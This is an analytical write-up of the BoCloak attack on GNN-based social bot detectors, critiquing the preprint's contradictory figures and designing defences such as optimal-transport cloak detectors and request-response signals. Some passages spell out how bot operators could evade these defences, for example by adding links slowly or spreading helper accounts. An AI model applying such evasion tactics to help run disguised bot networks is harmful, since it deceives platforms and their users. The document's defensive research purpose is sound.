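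These break-even points are rough because the F1 scores vary between runs, by as much as 0.14 for RobustGCN on BotSim-24, and the calculation ignores humans wrongly flagged as bots. Still, they show why a platform would want to know how common cloaking is before it adopts a defence. On a network like TwiBot-22, RobustGCN would probably let more bots through than it stopped unless most operators were already disguising their accounts.

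### Links or profiles

If the experiments followed the preprint's pseudocode, which copies profile features onto the target, the flip rates measure the combined effect of a new profile and a new neighbourhood. This matters especially for BotRGCN, which relies heavily on yes-or-no profile settings. The comparison with older attacks would also be unequal, because Mukherjee and colleagues set FGA, another of the four, to change only links.

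Most of the bots in Cresci-2015 have no recorded links. If BoCloak adds one link to such a bot and GNNGuard removes it, the graph returns to its original state and the detector should again classify the account as a bot. But BoCloak flips 98.91% of its targets with GNNGuard in place, so for most of these bots, either GNNGuard kept the added link or the copied profile was enough to change the prediction.

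A higher similarity threshold might help if GNNGuard kept the added links, but not if the copied profile caused the flips, because GNNGuard can only remove links. Two more tests would show which explanation is right: one in which the attack only copies the profile, and one in which it only adds links. Counting how many of the added links GNNGuard removes would also help.

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran each defence with a single group of settings, so their results don't show how stricter settings would perform. They describe the settings as "intentionally lightweight" and argue that any remaining weakness is therefore less likely to come from poor tuning. However, a stricter threshold of 0.5 might remove most of the added links, or so many real links that the detector became useless. A useful test would try several thresholds and report the flip rate and ordinary F1 for each.

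BoCloak probably had an advantage in these tests. Its pseudocode uses the detector's predictions to find bots that pass as human. If Mukherjee and colleagues updated those predictions for each defended detector, BoCloak could pick examples that had already got past the defence it faced. Nobody tuned the defences to BoCloak. The results therefore apply to off-the-shelf defences and don't measure how well the same methods would do after tuning against this kind of attack.

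### Figures that disagree

Several entries in the preprint contradict each other. The most serious problems affect the results for BotSim-24 with five links, where the defences seem to work best. The preprint gives BoCloak's flip rate against GNNGuard as 79.21% in one table and 89.21% in another, with the same spread of 1.02. Against RobustGCN, it gives 66.20% in one place and 44.00% in another.

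The lower table in each pair covers attacks with the feasibility rules switched off. Nearly all of BoCloak's other results are the same in both tables, which suggests that Mukherjee and colleagues carried them over instead of running the attack again. If they did run it again, the attack should have done at least as well with more freedom, but 44.00% is well below 66.20%. Depending on which figures are correct, GNNGuard's benefit is either 20 points or 10, and RobustGCN's is either 33 or 55.

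The defended and undefended results also don't seem to come from the same procedure. The undefended result of 99.33%, with a spread of 1.15, fits three runs of fifty targets each, in which the attack flipped 50, 50 and 49 bots. An average over three such runs can only move in steps of two-thirds of a point, from 78.67% to 79.33% for example, so it can't be the reported 79.21%. The figures for GRAND (92.28%) and RobustGCN (66.20%) don't fit either. There may be an innocent reason, such as more runs or fewer valid targets in the defended tests.

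Other errors affect the main results table, which is meant to cover a budget of one link:

- Six of BoCloak's results on TwiBot-22 are identical to results for three links in the appendix. They include the whole S-HGN row.
- FGA has a flip rate of 54.98% against BotRGCN with GRAND on BotSim-24, but 0.00% in the appendix. The larger number also appears in BoCloak's row, so it is probably a copying mistake.

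In the appendix, four results for random links still have "x.xx" where the spread should be.

Despite these caveats, the evidence is still strong that BoCloak evades undefended detectors far more often than the older attacks do, because the gaps are large and appear across many tests. The ranking of the defences is much less certain, because it depends mainly on the BotSim-24 figures.

Mukherjee and colleagues published the work at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in July 2026. The conference abstract does not settle any of the disputed entries. It repeats the preprint's claim of "up to 80.13% higher attack success rates", which doesn't match the preprint's own tables. BoCloak beats the best of the four older attacks by 95 percentage points on Cresci-2015 with BotRGCN and one link, and by 56 points on BotSim-24, so 80.13% is neither the largest nor the smallest gap.

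### A defence in three parts

Mukherjee and colleagues end their preprint with a one-paragraph proposal for a defence of their own. They argue that BoCloak works because it reshapes a bot's neighbourhood as a whole. They recommend a cloak detector, adversarial training with feasible perturbations, and the use of behaviour and content signals that stay steady over time. An operator would find these signals harder to keep up during a long evasion.

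The preprint reports no tests of any of them, and the ICML abstract mentions only the three existing defences. Mukherjee and colleagues also leave most of the design open, including how to choose the reference profiles, how different a neighbourhood must be before the platform acts, and how to combine the three measures.

The cloak detector and adversarial training address gaps in the existing defences. GNNGuard compares accounts one pair at a time, so it can miss a neighbourhood in which every link looks reasonable but the combination does not. GRAND trains on randomly missing accounts, but none of the three defences trains on the links an operator would add. A detector trained on such links with the correct label might learn to give them less weight.

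The third measure would matter most if copied profiles caused many of the flips, because neither a neighbourhood check nor training on altered links deals directly with a convincing profile. An operator can copy a biography once, but has to keep posting and interacting consistently for months. Testing this would require a record of how accounts change over time. Mukherjee and colleagues write in the preprint that suitable data, with dated content and metadata, is not yet available.

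## Comparing an account's neighbourhood with human and bot profiles

A cloak detector needs a way to describe a neighbourhood, a set of human and bot neighbourhoods to compare it with, and a measure of distance. Mukherjee and colleagues did not specify any of these when they proposed the detector, but their attack, BoCloak, already includes a version of each because it measures how far a bot's neighbourhood is from those of humans and other bots. A defender can reuse much of this, but some of BoCloak's design choices would work poorly in a detector.

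### Describing the neighbours

BoCloak turns each neighbour into a list of numbers that covers how many accounts the neighbour follows, how many follow it, the direction of its link with the account, the neighbour's profile, posts and age, and the difference in age between the two accounts. The list also includes the dataset's label for the neighbour, human or bot.

A defender should leave the neighbours' labels out of the comparison. A platform doesn't know every neighbour's true label, so it would have to use the GNN's predictions instead, and the cloak detector would then repeat the GNN's mistakes. Testing the detector with true labels would also overstate how well it would work in practice.

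The direction of the link needs a different code. BoCloak uses 0 for a mutual follow, 1 for a follower and 2 for an account that the bot follows. Treated as ordinary numbers, these codes arbitrarily put a mutual follow closer to a follower than to a followed account. A defender can avoid this by using two yes-or-no entries, one for whether the neighbour follows the account and one for whether the account follows the neighbour. The remaining features need similar ranges, or a degree in the thousands would outweigh an age in years. A defender can take logarithms of the degrees and scale the ages from 0 to 1.

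Each neighbour then gets a weight. BoCloak favours neighbours with many links and long histories:

$$a_v(u)=\big(1+\alpha_{\deg}\log(1+\deg(u))\big)\big(1+\alpha_{\text{time}}\,\text{age}(u)\big),\qquad w_v(u)=\frac{a_v(u)}{\sum_{u'}a_v(u')}$$

Here $a_v(u)$ is the importance of neighbour $u$ to account $v$, and $w_v(u)$ is its share of the total. Mukherjee and colleagues list settings of 0.8 for degree and 0.2 for time. If those settings apply here, a neighbour with 1,000 links and the maximum age has an importance of 7.8, and a neighbour with five links and an age of 0.1 has an importance of 2.5. If an account with three neighbours of the second kind then follows one of the first kind, the new neighbour has about half of the total weight.

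This would help an operator, who can follow famous accounts at will. Equal weights are safer. Weights that rise with the age of the link might be safer still, because an operator cannot backdate a follow.

The weighted neighbours make up the *neighbourhood distribution*:

$$\mu_v=\sum_{u\in N(v)}w_v(u)\,\delta_{\phi_v(u)}$$

where $\phi_v(u)$ is the neighbour's list of numbers and $\delta$ places the neighbour's weight at that point. An account with four equally weighted neighbours has a quarter of its mass at each of four points.

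### The optimal transport distance

Optimal transport treats two distributions as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to reshape one into the other. Suppose the account's neighbours have weights $a_i$, the neighbours in a reference profile have weights $b_j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from neighbour $i$ to neighbour $j$. The distance is

$$W(\mu,\nu)=\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_jP_{ij}=a_i,\ \ \sum_iP_{ij}=b_j$$

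The plan $P$ gives the amount of mass that moves from each neighbour to each point in the profile. The two conditions ensure that all the mass leaves the account's neighbourhood and that each point in the profile receives the right amount.

As a small example, take neighbours' ages as the only feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and measure each move by the difference in age. The human profile is {0.4, 0.8} and the bot profile is {0.1, 0.3}, with equal weights. An account has two neighbours, aged 0.1 and 0.2. With a single feature, matching neighbours to the profile in order of age, starting with the youngest, keeps the total movement smallest. To reach the human profile, half the mass moves 0.3 and half moves 0.6, so the distance is 0.45. To reach the bot profile, half the mass stays put and half moves 0.1, so the distance is 0.05.

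The *margin* is the distance to the human profile minus the distance to the bot profile:

$$m(v)=d_H(v)-d_B(v)$$

Here it is 0.45 − 0.05 = +0.40. A positive margin means that the neighbourhood looks more like a bot's.

With several features, there is no single order in which to match the neighbours, and the calculation becomes slower. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, puts the cost of an exact solution at no less than the order of $d^3\log d$ for two distributions with $d$ points each. His faster version adds a term that rewards plans for spreading the mass out:

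$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\ \Big[\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}-\varepsilon\,H(P)\Big]$$

under the same conditions as before. $H(P)=-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$ is the plan's entropy, which grows as the mass spreads out, and the setting $\varepsilon$ controls how much the plan spreads. The solution has the form $P^\star=\mathrm{diag}(u)\,K\,\mathrm{diag}(v)$, where $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the vectors $u$ and $v$ by repeating two steps:

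$$u\leftarrow \frac{a}{Kv},\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{b}{K^{\top}u}$$

The division is entry by entry. The steps rescale the rows and columns in turn until both have the right totals (*A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods*, 2020). The distance is then $\sum P^\star_{ij}C_{ij}$, without the extra term.

For neighbourhoods of $m$ and $n$ accounts, $T$ rounds take time proportional to $Tmn$. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet, 2017) proved that this approach can approximate the exact distance in time nearly proportional to the size of the cost table. With the 30 rounds BoCloak uses, comparing an account with ten neighbours to 1,000 reference accounts with twenty neighbours each takes about 12 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Comparing every bot in TwiBot-22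 with every human would take 120 billion distance calculations, so a platform would need to limit the number of reference accounts.

The faster version changes the distances slightly. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the example account's distance from the bot profile rises from 0.05 to 0.088, while its distance from the human profile stays at 0.45. The bot profile's self-distance is 0.054 rather than zero. A common correction takes the distance between two distributions and subtracts half of each one's self-distance. In the margin, the account's own term cancels, and the profiles' terms combine into a constant that can be included in the threshold. If the profiles differ from one account to the next, so does the constant, and the correction matters more.

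A large $\varepsilon$ causes a worse problem, because the plan then spreads each neighbour's mass across the whole profile. If the cost is a squared distance, as in BoCloak, the margin ends up depending only on the average of the neighbours' vectors rather than on their whole distribution. Consistent with this, BoCloak's flip rate on BotSim-24 fell from 99.33% at $\varepsilon=0.2$ to 18.00% at $\varepsilon=1$. On TwiBot-22 it was still 92.67% at $\varepsilon=1$ but fell to 32.00% at $\varepsilon=10$. These results are for an attack rather than a detector, but they suggest that a defender would have to choose $\varepsilon$ separately for each network.

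### Choosing the reference profiles

Mukherjee and colleagues define the margin using the distance to the closest human account, $d_H$, and the distance to the closest other bot, $d_B$. This handles varied accounts well because an unusual person needs only one similar person among the examples. But the distances also depend on how many examples each class has. TwiBot-22 has six times as many humans as bots, so the closest human will tend to be nearer just because there are more humans to choose from. Drawing equal numbers from each class removes that bias.

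Another option is a class average, which pools the neighbours of all known humans into one distribution and those of all known bots into another. Each account then needs only two comparisons. The pools can be very large. Based on their average degree, TwiBot-22's humans have about six million links in total. A defender could sample a few hundred points or use a method designed for large sets, such as the one in *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018).

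A class's average profile may not resemble any account in the class. Suppose half of all humans have only neighbours aged 0.4 and the other half have only neighbours aged 0.8. The average human profile is then {0.4, 0.8}. A human with neighbours {0.8, 0.8} is 0.2 away from this average, while an account with one neighbour of each age matches it exactly, even though no human has such a neighbourhood.

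One profile per type of account is a reasonable compromise. A platform might have separate human profiles for newcomers, long-standing users and organisations, and separate bot profiles for fake followers and for bots that post text from language models. The types should depend on traits that an operator cannot easily change, such as the account's age. If the types depended on the biography, an operator could pick whichever one had the easiest profile to match. Adding more types also has a drawback, because each new human profile gives a disguised bot another target.

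### How a cloak changes the margin

The detector flags an account if its margin is above a threshold, and the obvious way to set the threshold is to decide how many humans the platform is willing to flag by mistake. If the detector caught half of the bots in TwiBot-22 and wrongly flagged 1% of the humans, about 89% of the flagged accounts would be bots. If it wrongly flagged 5%, only 62% would be bots.

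If the account in the age example gains two links to accounts aged 0.8, its neighbours become {0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8}, each with a quarter of the weight. The distance to the human profile falls from 0.45 to 0.125, because the new neighbours match half of that profile. The distance to the bot profile rises from 0.05 to 0.275. The margin is therefore −0.15, and with a threshold of zero the account passes as human.

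A successful cloak lowers the number that a simple cloak detector uses, because BoCloak copies the neighbourhoods of low-margin bots that already pass as human. If the defender uses the same features, reference accounts and distance as the attack, the detector will tend to rate the best disguises as least suspicious.

Lowering the threshold catches more disguised bots but also flags more real people. Suppose that each neighbour of a real person is equally likely to be aged 0.4 or 0.8. Among real people with four neighbours, one in sixteen will have only neighbours aged 0.4, which gives a margin of exactly zero. A threshold low enough to catch the disguised bot at −0.15 would flag all of these people. If the operator adds a third link to an account aged 0.8, the bot's margin falls to −0.20, and catching it would mean flagging about 19% of real people with five neighbours, three times the earlier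 share.

The margin can still expose attacks that fool the GNN without making the whole neighbourhood look human. To detect an attack like BoCloak, the defender needs a distance measure other than the attacker's, or traces that the margin doesn't capture.

### Kernels and likelihood ratios

Changing the type of distance does not solve this problem. One alternative is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares distributions with a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two points are. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives its square as

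$$\text{MMD}^2(\mu,\nu)=E[k(X,X')]-2E[k(X,Y)]+E[k(Y,Y')]$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $\mu$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $\nu$. There is no transport plan to find, so MMD is simpler to compute. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The standard unbiased estimate, which appears in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), divides by $n(n-1)$ and so doesn't work for an account with one neighbour. The margin avoids this difficulty, because the term that compares the account's neighbours with each other appears in both distances and cancels:

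$$\text{MMD}^2(\mu,H)-\text{MMD}^2(\mu,B)=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\bar k_B(x_i)-\bar k_H(x_i)\big]+\text{constant}$$

Here $\bar k_B(x_i)$ and $\bar k_H(x_i)$ are neighbour $i$'s average similarities to the bot and human profiles. The cancellation reduces the computation, but it also removes the reason for using whole distributions. Each neighbour contributes a fixed score regardless of the others, so an unusual combination of ordinary neighbours has no effect. In the age example, with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.3, the two added links lower this margin from +0.85 to −0.22, so the disguise works here too.

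A likelihood ratio asks how much more probable the neighbours would be around a bot than around a human:

$$\Lambda(v)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i\mid\text{bot})}{p(x_i\mid\text{human})}$$

*Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (Ran, Xiao and Xu, 2025) takes a related approach. It examines small patterns of links around an account, including whether the accounts in each pattern are humans or bots, and uses a naive Bayes model to combine the evidence.

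The ratio's main advantage is that it accounts for how common bots are and how much evidence there is. Suppose half of a human's neighbours are old but only a tenth of a bot's are. Each young neighbour multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by 1.8, and each old one multiplies them by 0.2, so two young neighbours multiply them by 3.24. In a network like TwiBot-22, where humans outnumber bots six to one, the account still has only a 35% chance of being a bot. A distance margin could be large for the same account without reflecting how weak the evidence was.

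But the product treats neighbours as independent, although an operator chooses them together. Adding two old neighbours reduces the factor from 3.24 to 0.13. The method also needs a probability for every kind of neighbour, which is hard to estimate when the features include hundreds of numbers describing posts. So a likelihood ratio over a small set of simple features seems better for accounts with a few links, while optimal transport seems better for accounts with dozens.

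### What the comparison can add to a GNN

In the age example, the original account's distances to the human and bot profiles, 0.45 and 0.05, are exactly the differences in average age. Its neighbours have an average age of 0.15, compared with 0.6 for the human profile and 0.2 for the bot profile. The example therefore doesn't support the usual argument for comparing distributions, which is that a GNN loses detail when it averages an account's neighbours.

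Comparing whole distributions gives the defender information that the raw average leaves out, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision. If the operator adds three links to accounts aged 0.9 instead, the neighbours are {0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9}. Their average age is 0.6, the same as in the human profile, but their transport distance from that profile is 0.20. The account still passes because it is farther from the bot profile, at 0.40, which gives it a margin of −0.20. A GNN can also recover some of the detail lost in averaging if it transforms each neighbour's features first. For example, the average of squared ages would separate these neighbours from the human profile.

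Treating link directions separately looks more useful. Suppose the two original neighbours, aged 0.1 and 0.2, are followers, and the bot then follows two accounts aged 0.8. If the same profiles apply to both directions, the margin stays at +0.40 for followers and is −0.40 for followed accounts. Pooling all four neighbours hides the bot, but a rule that flags an account when either direction looks bot-like still catches it. To evade this rule, the operator would need older followers, which are harder to get than older accounts to follow.

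BotRGCN already processes follows and followers separately, but it then adds their contributions together, so human-like follows can offset bot-like followers. A rule that checks each direction separately prevents this. It may help somewhat against BoCloak, which relies mainly on follows from bots. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the bot neighbours of disguised accounts in TwiBot-22 tended to be newer accounts. The drawback of separate checks is that each has fewer neighbours to judge, and two checks produce more false alarms than one.

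A second detector is also valuable if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a GNN misses 40 of every 100 bots and a cloak detector misses 50. If their mistakes are independent, 20 bots escape both, but if the cloak detector misses every bot that the GNN misses, all 40 do. The useful measurement is therefore the share of the GNN's missed bots that the cloak detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

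BoCloak's learned distance would do badly on that measure. In the appendix, training gives low margins to bots that the GNN misclassifies and high margins to bots that it classifies correctly. This helps an attacker find the GNN's weak spots, but a defender who reused the distance would partly be copying the GNN. The training rule in the main text instead uses true labels to bring accounts of the same class together and push different classes apart. A defender should use that rule or set the costs by hand.

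The platform should never clear an account that the GNN has flagged just because its margin is low, since an operator can lower the margin with a few links. If the cloak detector can only add suspicion, a disguise that fools it leaves the platform no worse off than with the GNN alone.

### Accounts with few neighbours or none

Bots in TwiBot-22 have only a few links on average, and even a real person's handful of neighbours can look quite different from the profile. If each neighbour is equally likely to be aged 0.4 or 0.8, a person's average distance from the human profile depends on the number of neighbours:

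| Neighbours | Average distance from the human profile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.016 |

These distances come from chance alone, since everybody in the example has the same tendencies. The threshold should therefore depend on the number of neighbours. A platform could set it by comparing each account with humans who have about as many links.

More features make the problem worse. If neighbours vary freely along $d$ features, with $d$ above two, the error in the transport distance shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of neighbours. With ten features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many neighbours. Kernel methods also need enough data. *Compress Then Test* (2023) notes that kernel tests can tell any two distributions apart "given sufficiently large samples", but four neighbours are a small sample. For accounts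 with few neighbours, a few well-chosen features will probably work better than a long description of every neighbour's posts.

An account with no neighbours has no distribution to compare with the profiles, so the detector should return no verdict. Treating an empty neighbourhood as a sign of a bot would work well on Cresci-2015, where most bots have no recorded links, but on a platform with the full graph it would mostly flag people who had just signed up.

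The margin is hardly more useful for an account with one neighbour, because whoever chose that link determined the entire distribution. A platform could require a minimum number of links before using the margin.

### How many links to look across

Looking two links out instead of one gives the detector far more accounts to work with. One bot described by Mukherjee and colleagues has only five links but about 1,020 accounts in its two-hop neighbourhood. They define their method for any $k$ but use $k=1$ in their experiments.

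Of those 1,020 accounts, about 92% are human, compared with 86% in TwiBot-22 as a whole, so the wider neighbourhood would provide almost no evidence that the account is a bot. A wider neighbourhood can reflect the network around a few popular accounts. An operator can also manipulate it easily, since following one celebrity can add thousands of ordinary people at two hops.

A defender can limit the celebrity's influence by giving each direct neighbour the same total weight and dividing that weight among its own neighbours:

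$$\mu_v^{(2)}=\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}\mu_u$$

If a bot has five neighbours and one of them is a celebrity it follows, that celebrity then accounts for a fifth of the distribution, however many followers they have.

Checking only direct neighbours ($k=1$) helps against indirect attacks. Wang and colleagues' indirect helper link can change a two-layer GNN's verdict, but it doesn't change the target's direct neighbours, or their margin if that is computed from features the extra follow doesn't alter. It therefore makes sense to start with $k=1$ and score any two-hop comparison separately, so that a large and mostly human outer neighbourhood cannot hide a suspicious inner one.

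### Label errors and changing behaviour

Labelling errors distort the reference profiles. If 10% of the human profile really comes from bots and 10% of the bot profile from humans, the first account's distances in the age example become 0.41 and 0.09, and its margin falls from +0.40 to +0.32. A class average therefore tolerates a moderate number of random errors. Comparison with the nearest examples is more fragile, because a single bot labelled "human" can bring $d_H$ close to zero for every bot that resembles it.

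The errors can also be concentrated in one class. If the 9.5% error rate from the expert check holds for all of TwiBot-22 and a third of the errors are humans labelled "bot", they would make up about 23% of the bot profile, because so few accounts have that label. The other two-thirds, bots labelled "human", would make up about 7% of the human profile.

Label errors are also unlikely to be random. Labellers most often miss bots that look human, so the human profile will tend to contain the disguises that the detector is supposed to find. TwiBot-22's labels also came partly from GNNs, which weakens the claim that a cloak detector trained on those labels makes independent mistakes. A small set of accounts checked by hand would probably make a better profile than a large set labelled automatically.

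Even a correct profile goes out of date. If an event brings many new people to a platform, they may mostly follow friends who joined at the same time. A newcomer with neighbours aged 0.1 and 0.2 has the same margin as the bot in the example, +0.40, so a profile based on older users would flag many of these newcomers. Descriptions of posts may go out of date faster than patterns of age, particularly as more people write with the help of language models.

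Updating the profiles regularly is the natural solution, but if the platform uses labels from its own systems, bots that evaded detection would enter the human profile and help similar bots to pass. Retraining a GNN on such labels carries the same risk. The platform needs some human accounts whose labels don't depend on either detector, such as those that reviewers identify in a fresh random sample each month.

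Such a sample could also show whether the current profile is still accurate. An ordinary statistical test may find no difference simply because the sample is too small. The tests in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) are designed to show that two distributions are close, which a platform needs to know before it keeps using an old profile. If the monthly sample can't show this, the platform should rebuild the human profile and reset the threshold before it relies on the margin again.

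## What still gives a disguised account away

A bot that passes the margin test has a set of neighbours that looks like a real person's. But a platform also has records of how people responded to the account, which other accounts share its neighbours, when each link appeared and what the account has posted since. Researchers have tested some of these signals, though not against BoCloak. The best evidence comes from Facebook, which also records the friend requests that people refuse. Even a good signal would flag many real people, because disguised bots are rare.

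### How people respond to the account

An operator chooses whom a bot approaches but not how they react. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, used both facts to find fake Facebook accounts less than a week old. Their algorithm, SybilEdge, starts from the share of new accounts that are fake, $\pi$, and updates the odds with every friend request:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{j}\frac{r_j^{F}}{r_j^{R}}\cdot\frac{A_j^{F}}{A_j^{R}}$$

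Here $p$ is the probability that the account is fake. For each person $j$ who receives a request, $r_j^F$ and $r_j^R$ are the chances that a fake and a real account would choose that person. $A_j^F$ and $A_j^R$ are the chances that the person would respond as they did if the request came from a fake account and if it came from a real one.

Suppose that 5% of new accounts are fake, and that each recipient accepts 80% of requests from real people and 40% from fakes. If we ignore the sender's choice of recipients, each rejection triples the odds that the sender is fake, and each acceptance halves them. The probability that the sender is fake is then 59% after three rejections, 19% after two rejections and one acceptance, and below 1% after three acceptances.

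SybilEdge gives no weight to an acceptance from somebody who accepts everyone, because that person accepts fakes and real people at the same rate. This is useful against cloaks because a bot can collect human links by finding such people, and a GNN or a margin would count those links as human neighbours.

Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of requests and tested it on accounts that joined the following week. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. SybilEdge reached 0.91 for accounts that had sent more than 15 requests. Ranking accounts by their overall rejection rate generally gave an AUC below 0.7, so who rejects an account matters as well as how often.

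They also compared SybilEdge with older algorithms on a network of about a million users in one country. The older algorithms assume that fake accounts have few links with real people. The best of them peaked at 0.77 and fell to chance level for accounts that had sent more than 45 requests, largely because some fake accounts had befriended many people who accept every request.

When SybilEdge used only the responses and ignored the choice of recipients, its AUC fell to 0.80. That figure is the better guide to how it would do against a careful operator, who can imitate a real person's choice of recipients more easily than the responses a real person gets. The test labels came from Facebook's own classifiers, so a fake account that had fooled them counted as real.

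Waiting for responses gives a bot time to reach people. Breuer, Tingley and colleagues (2023), in *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks*, therefore designed PreAttacK, which uses requests before anyone has answered them. It relies on a pattern in Facebook's data, where some people attract far more requests from fakes than from real newcomers, and others attract far fewer. If a new account sends a request to person $v$, PreAttacK multiplies the odds that it is fake by

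$$\frac{(\alpha+F_v)/(\alpha|V|+F)}{(\alpha+R_v)/(\alpha|V|+R)}$$

$F_v$ and $R_v$ are the numbers of requests that $v$ has already received from fake and real accounts, $F$ and $R$ are the totals across the network, and $|V|$ is the number of existing users. The small constant $\alpha$ keeps a zero count from driving the odds to zero or infinity. If $v$ has received 10 of the 10,000 requests sent by fake accounts and 10 of the 100,000 sent by real accounts, a request to $v$ raises the new account's odds of being fake about tenfold. Requests that the new account receives are scored the same way, using the sender's past requests to fake and real accounts.

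PreAttacK reached an AUC of about 0.9 after an account had sent and received 20 requests in total. Among fakes that eventually befriended a real person, the median account sent 16 requests before it succeeded, or 29 counting those it received. PreAttacK can therefore often identify a fake before it befriends a real person.

An operator can freely choose who its bots send requests to, but it can't see the platform's counts, so it has to guess which choices look normal. Incoming requests are harder to fake. The operator could send them from helper accounts, but once the platform has caught some of the bots a helper approached, a request from that helper makes the next bot it approaches look more suspicious. PreAttacK also ignores requests between new accounts, so an operator can't make a batch of new accounts look real by having them send requests to one another.

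Both methods would need changes for X, where most follows take effect without approval. A platform could count follow-backs as acceptances and blocks or spam reports as rejections. A follow that gets no response is harder to interpret, because the person may not have noticed it or may be a celebrity who follows nobody back. Breuer and colleagues expect PreAttacK to work on Twitter follows but tested it on Facebook. TwiBot-22 doesn't record blocks or ignored follows, so outside researchers can't use it to test the response signal.

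### Neighbours that many accounts share

A disguise that looks normal on one account can look suspicious when several accounts use it. In BoCloak's pseudocode, for example, the disguised account shares followers with the account it copies. A platform could look for shared followers by comparing accounts with each other instead of with a reference profile.

The comparison should give more weight to obscure neighbours. If a fifth of all accounts follow a celebrity, 4% of random pairs share that link by chance. One simple weight is the logarithm of the neighbour's rarity, which is the total number of accounts divided by the number linked to that neighbour. The celebrity then gets a weight of $\ln 5$, or 1.6, while an account with 30 links in a network of a million gets 10.4.

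Real people share obscure neighbours too. Thirty pupils in the same class may follow one another and very few other people, so a platform needs further evidence that one operator runs the accounts. Registration records can help, for example when several fake accounts register from the same IP address, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe, but people in the same family or university also share addresses.

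An operator needs more helpers to avoid overlap. If each helper follows 30 bots, 34 helpers can give each of 1,000 bots one follow. If the platform investigates any obscure account that follows more than three suspicious accounts, the operator needs 334 helpers to stay within that limit. The operator also has to keep the helpers unconnected to one another because, as Mukherjee and colleagues note, one flagged bot can lead to bans for the accounts connected to it.

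Testing accounts as a group can also reveal a disguise that testing each one separately would miss. *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* (Zhang, Regol and colleagues, 2021) develops a kernel test of whether an attacker has altered a given set of nodes. Suppose each of 30 accounts scores half a standard deviation above normal, which is unremarkable for one account. If the scores are independent, their average is 2.7 standard errors above normal. However, accounts that share neighbours don't have independent scores, so the real evidence would be weaker. The platform also has to decide which accounts to test together.

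### A sudden change

If a platform keeps dated records of links, it can compare an account's current neighbourhood with its neighbourhood a month earlier. In the age example from the previous section, a bot with neighbours aged 0.1 and 0.2 added two aged 0.8. The transport distance between its old and new neighbourhoods is 0.325. For a person with two neighbours aged 0.4 and two aged 0.8 who makes the same additions, the distance is only 0.067.

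New users are the main source of false alarms. If a user's only neighbour has an age of 0.4 and the user adds two with an age of 0.8, the mean age of their neighbours rises by 0.267, almost as much as the bot's changed. New users' neighbourhoods change quickly because they have just started building them, so the threshold should depend on the account's age and number of links. A new job or a viral post can have a similar effect on an established account.

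An operator can avoid a sudden change by working slowly. At one change a month, the attack that removed five links and added four would take nine months, and the GNN could still detect the bot for much of that time. An operator who starts with a new account avoids the problem altogether, because there is no earlier neighbourhood to compare. This is a serious gap, since Mukherjee and colleagues formally define their attack as the addition of a new bot. A history check therefore works best against old accounts that an operator has repurposed, bought or hijacked.

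### A neighbourhood unlike any other

The margin shows only which profile is closer, so an account that is far from both can still pass. If every real person's neighbours are aged either 0.4 or 0.8, no real person's neighbourhood matches that of the disguised bot in the age example, and the closest is 0.125 away. Checking that distance would catch the bot even though the margin doesn't.

In real networks, though, some people have neighbourhoods unlike anybody else's. An operator can also copy another account's neighbourhood completely, which leaves nothing unusual to find. This check is therefore most useful when a bot keeps some of its old links, perhaps because it needs them to do its job.

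Researchers have tested a related idea on altered graphs. Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, looked for nodes whose predicted class disagrees with those of their neighbours, and for neighbours that disagree with one another:

$$\text{prox}_1(i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j),\qquad \text{prox}_2(i)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\ne k} D_{\text{KL}}(p_j\,\|\,p_k)$$

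Node $i$ has $n$ neighbours, and $p_i$ is the GNN's list of class probabilities for node $i$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. If a detector gives one account a 10% chance of being a bot and another a 90% chance, the divergence between them is 1.76. An account with two neighbours at 10% and two at 90% has a $\text{prox}_2$ of 1.17, and $\text{prox}_2$ is zero if all the neighbours have the same prediction.

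Zhang and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the logarithms of these values for unaltered nodes and flagged any node far enough into the upper tail. They used two citation networks and a network of political blogs. The test found between 77.5% and 88.5% of the nodes altered by Nettack, with a false alarm rate below 15%. It did worse against Meta-attack, which spreads its changes across the graph, with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.73.

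The results may not carry over to BoCloak, which is built to make the area around the target look normal. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their test works because Nettack keeps the graph's overall statistics normal but not those around the target. Bots also tend to have human neighbours, so disagreement is common around them without any attack. Disagreement would be more informative if the detector classified an account as human but most of its followers as bots, though an operator could avoid this by using helpers that also pass as human. $\text{prox}_2$ is also undefined for an account with a single neighbour.

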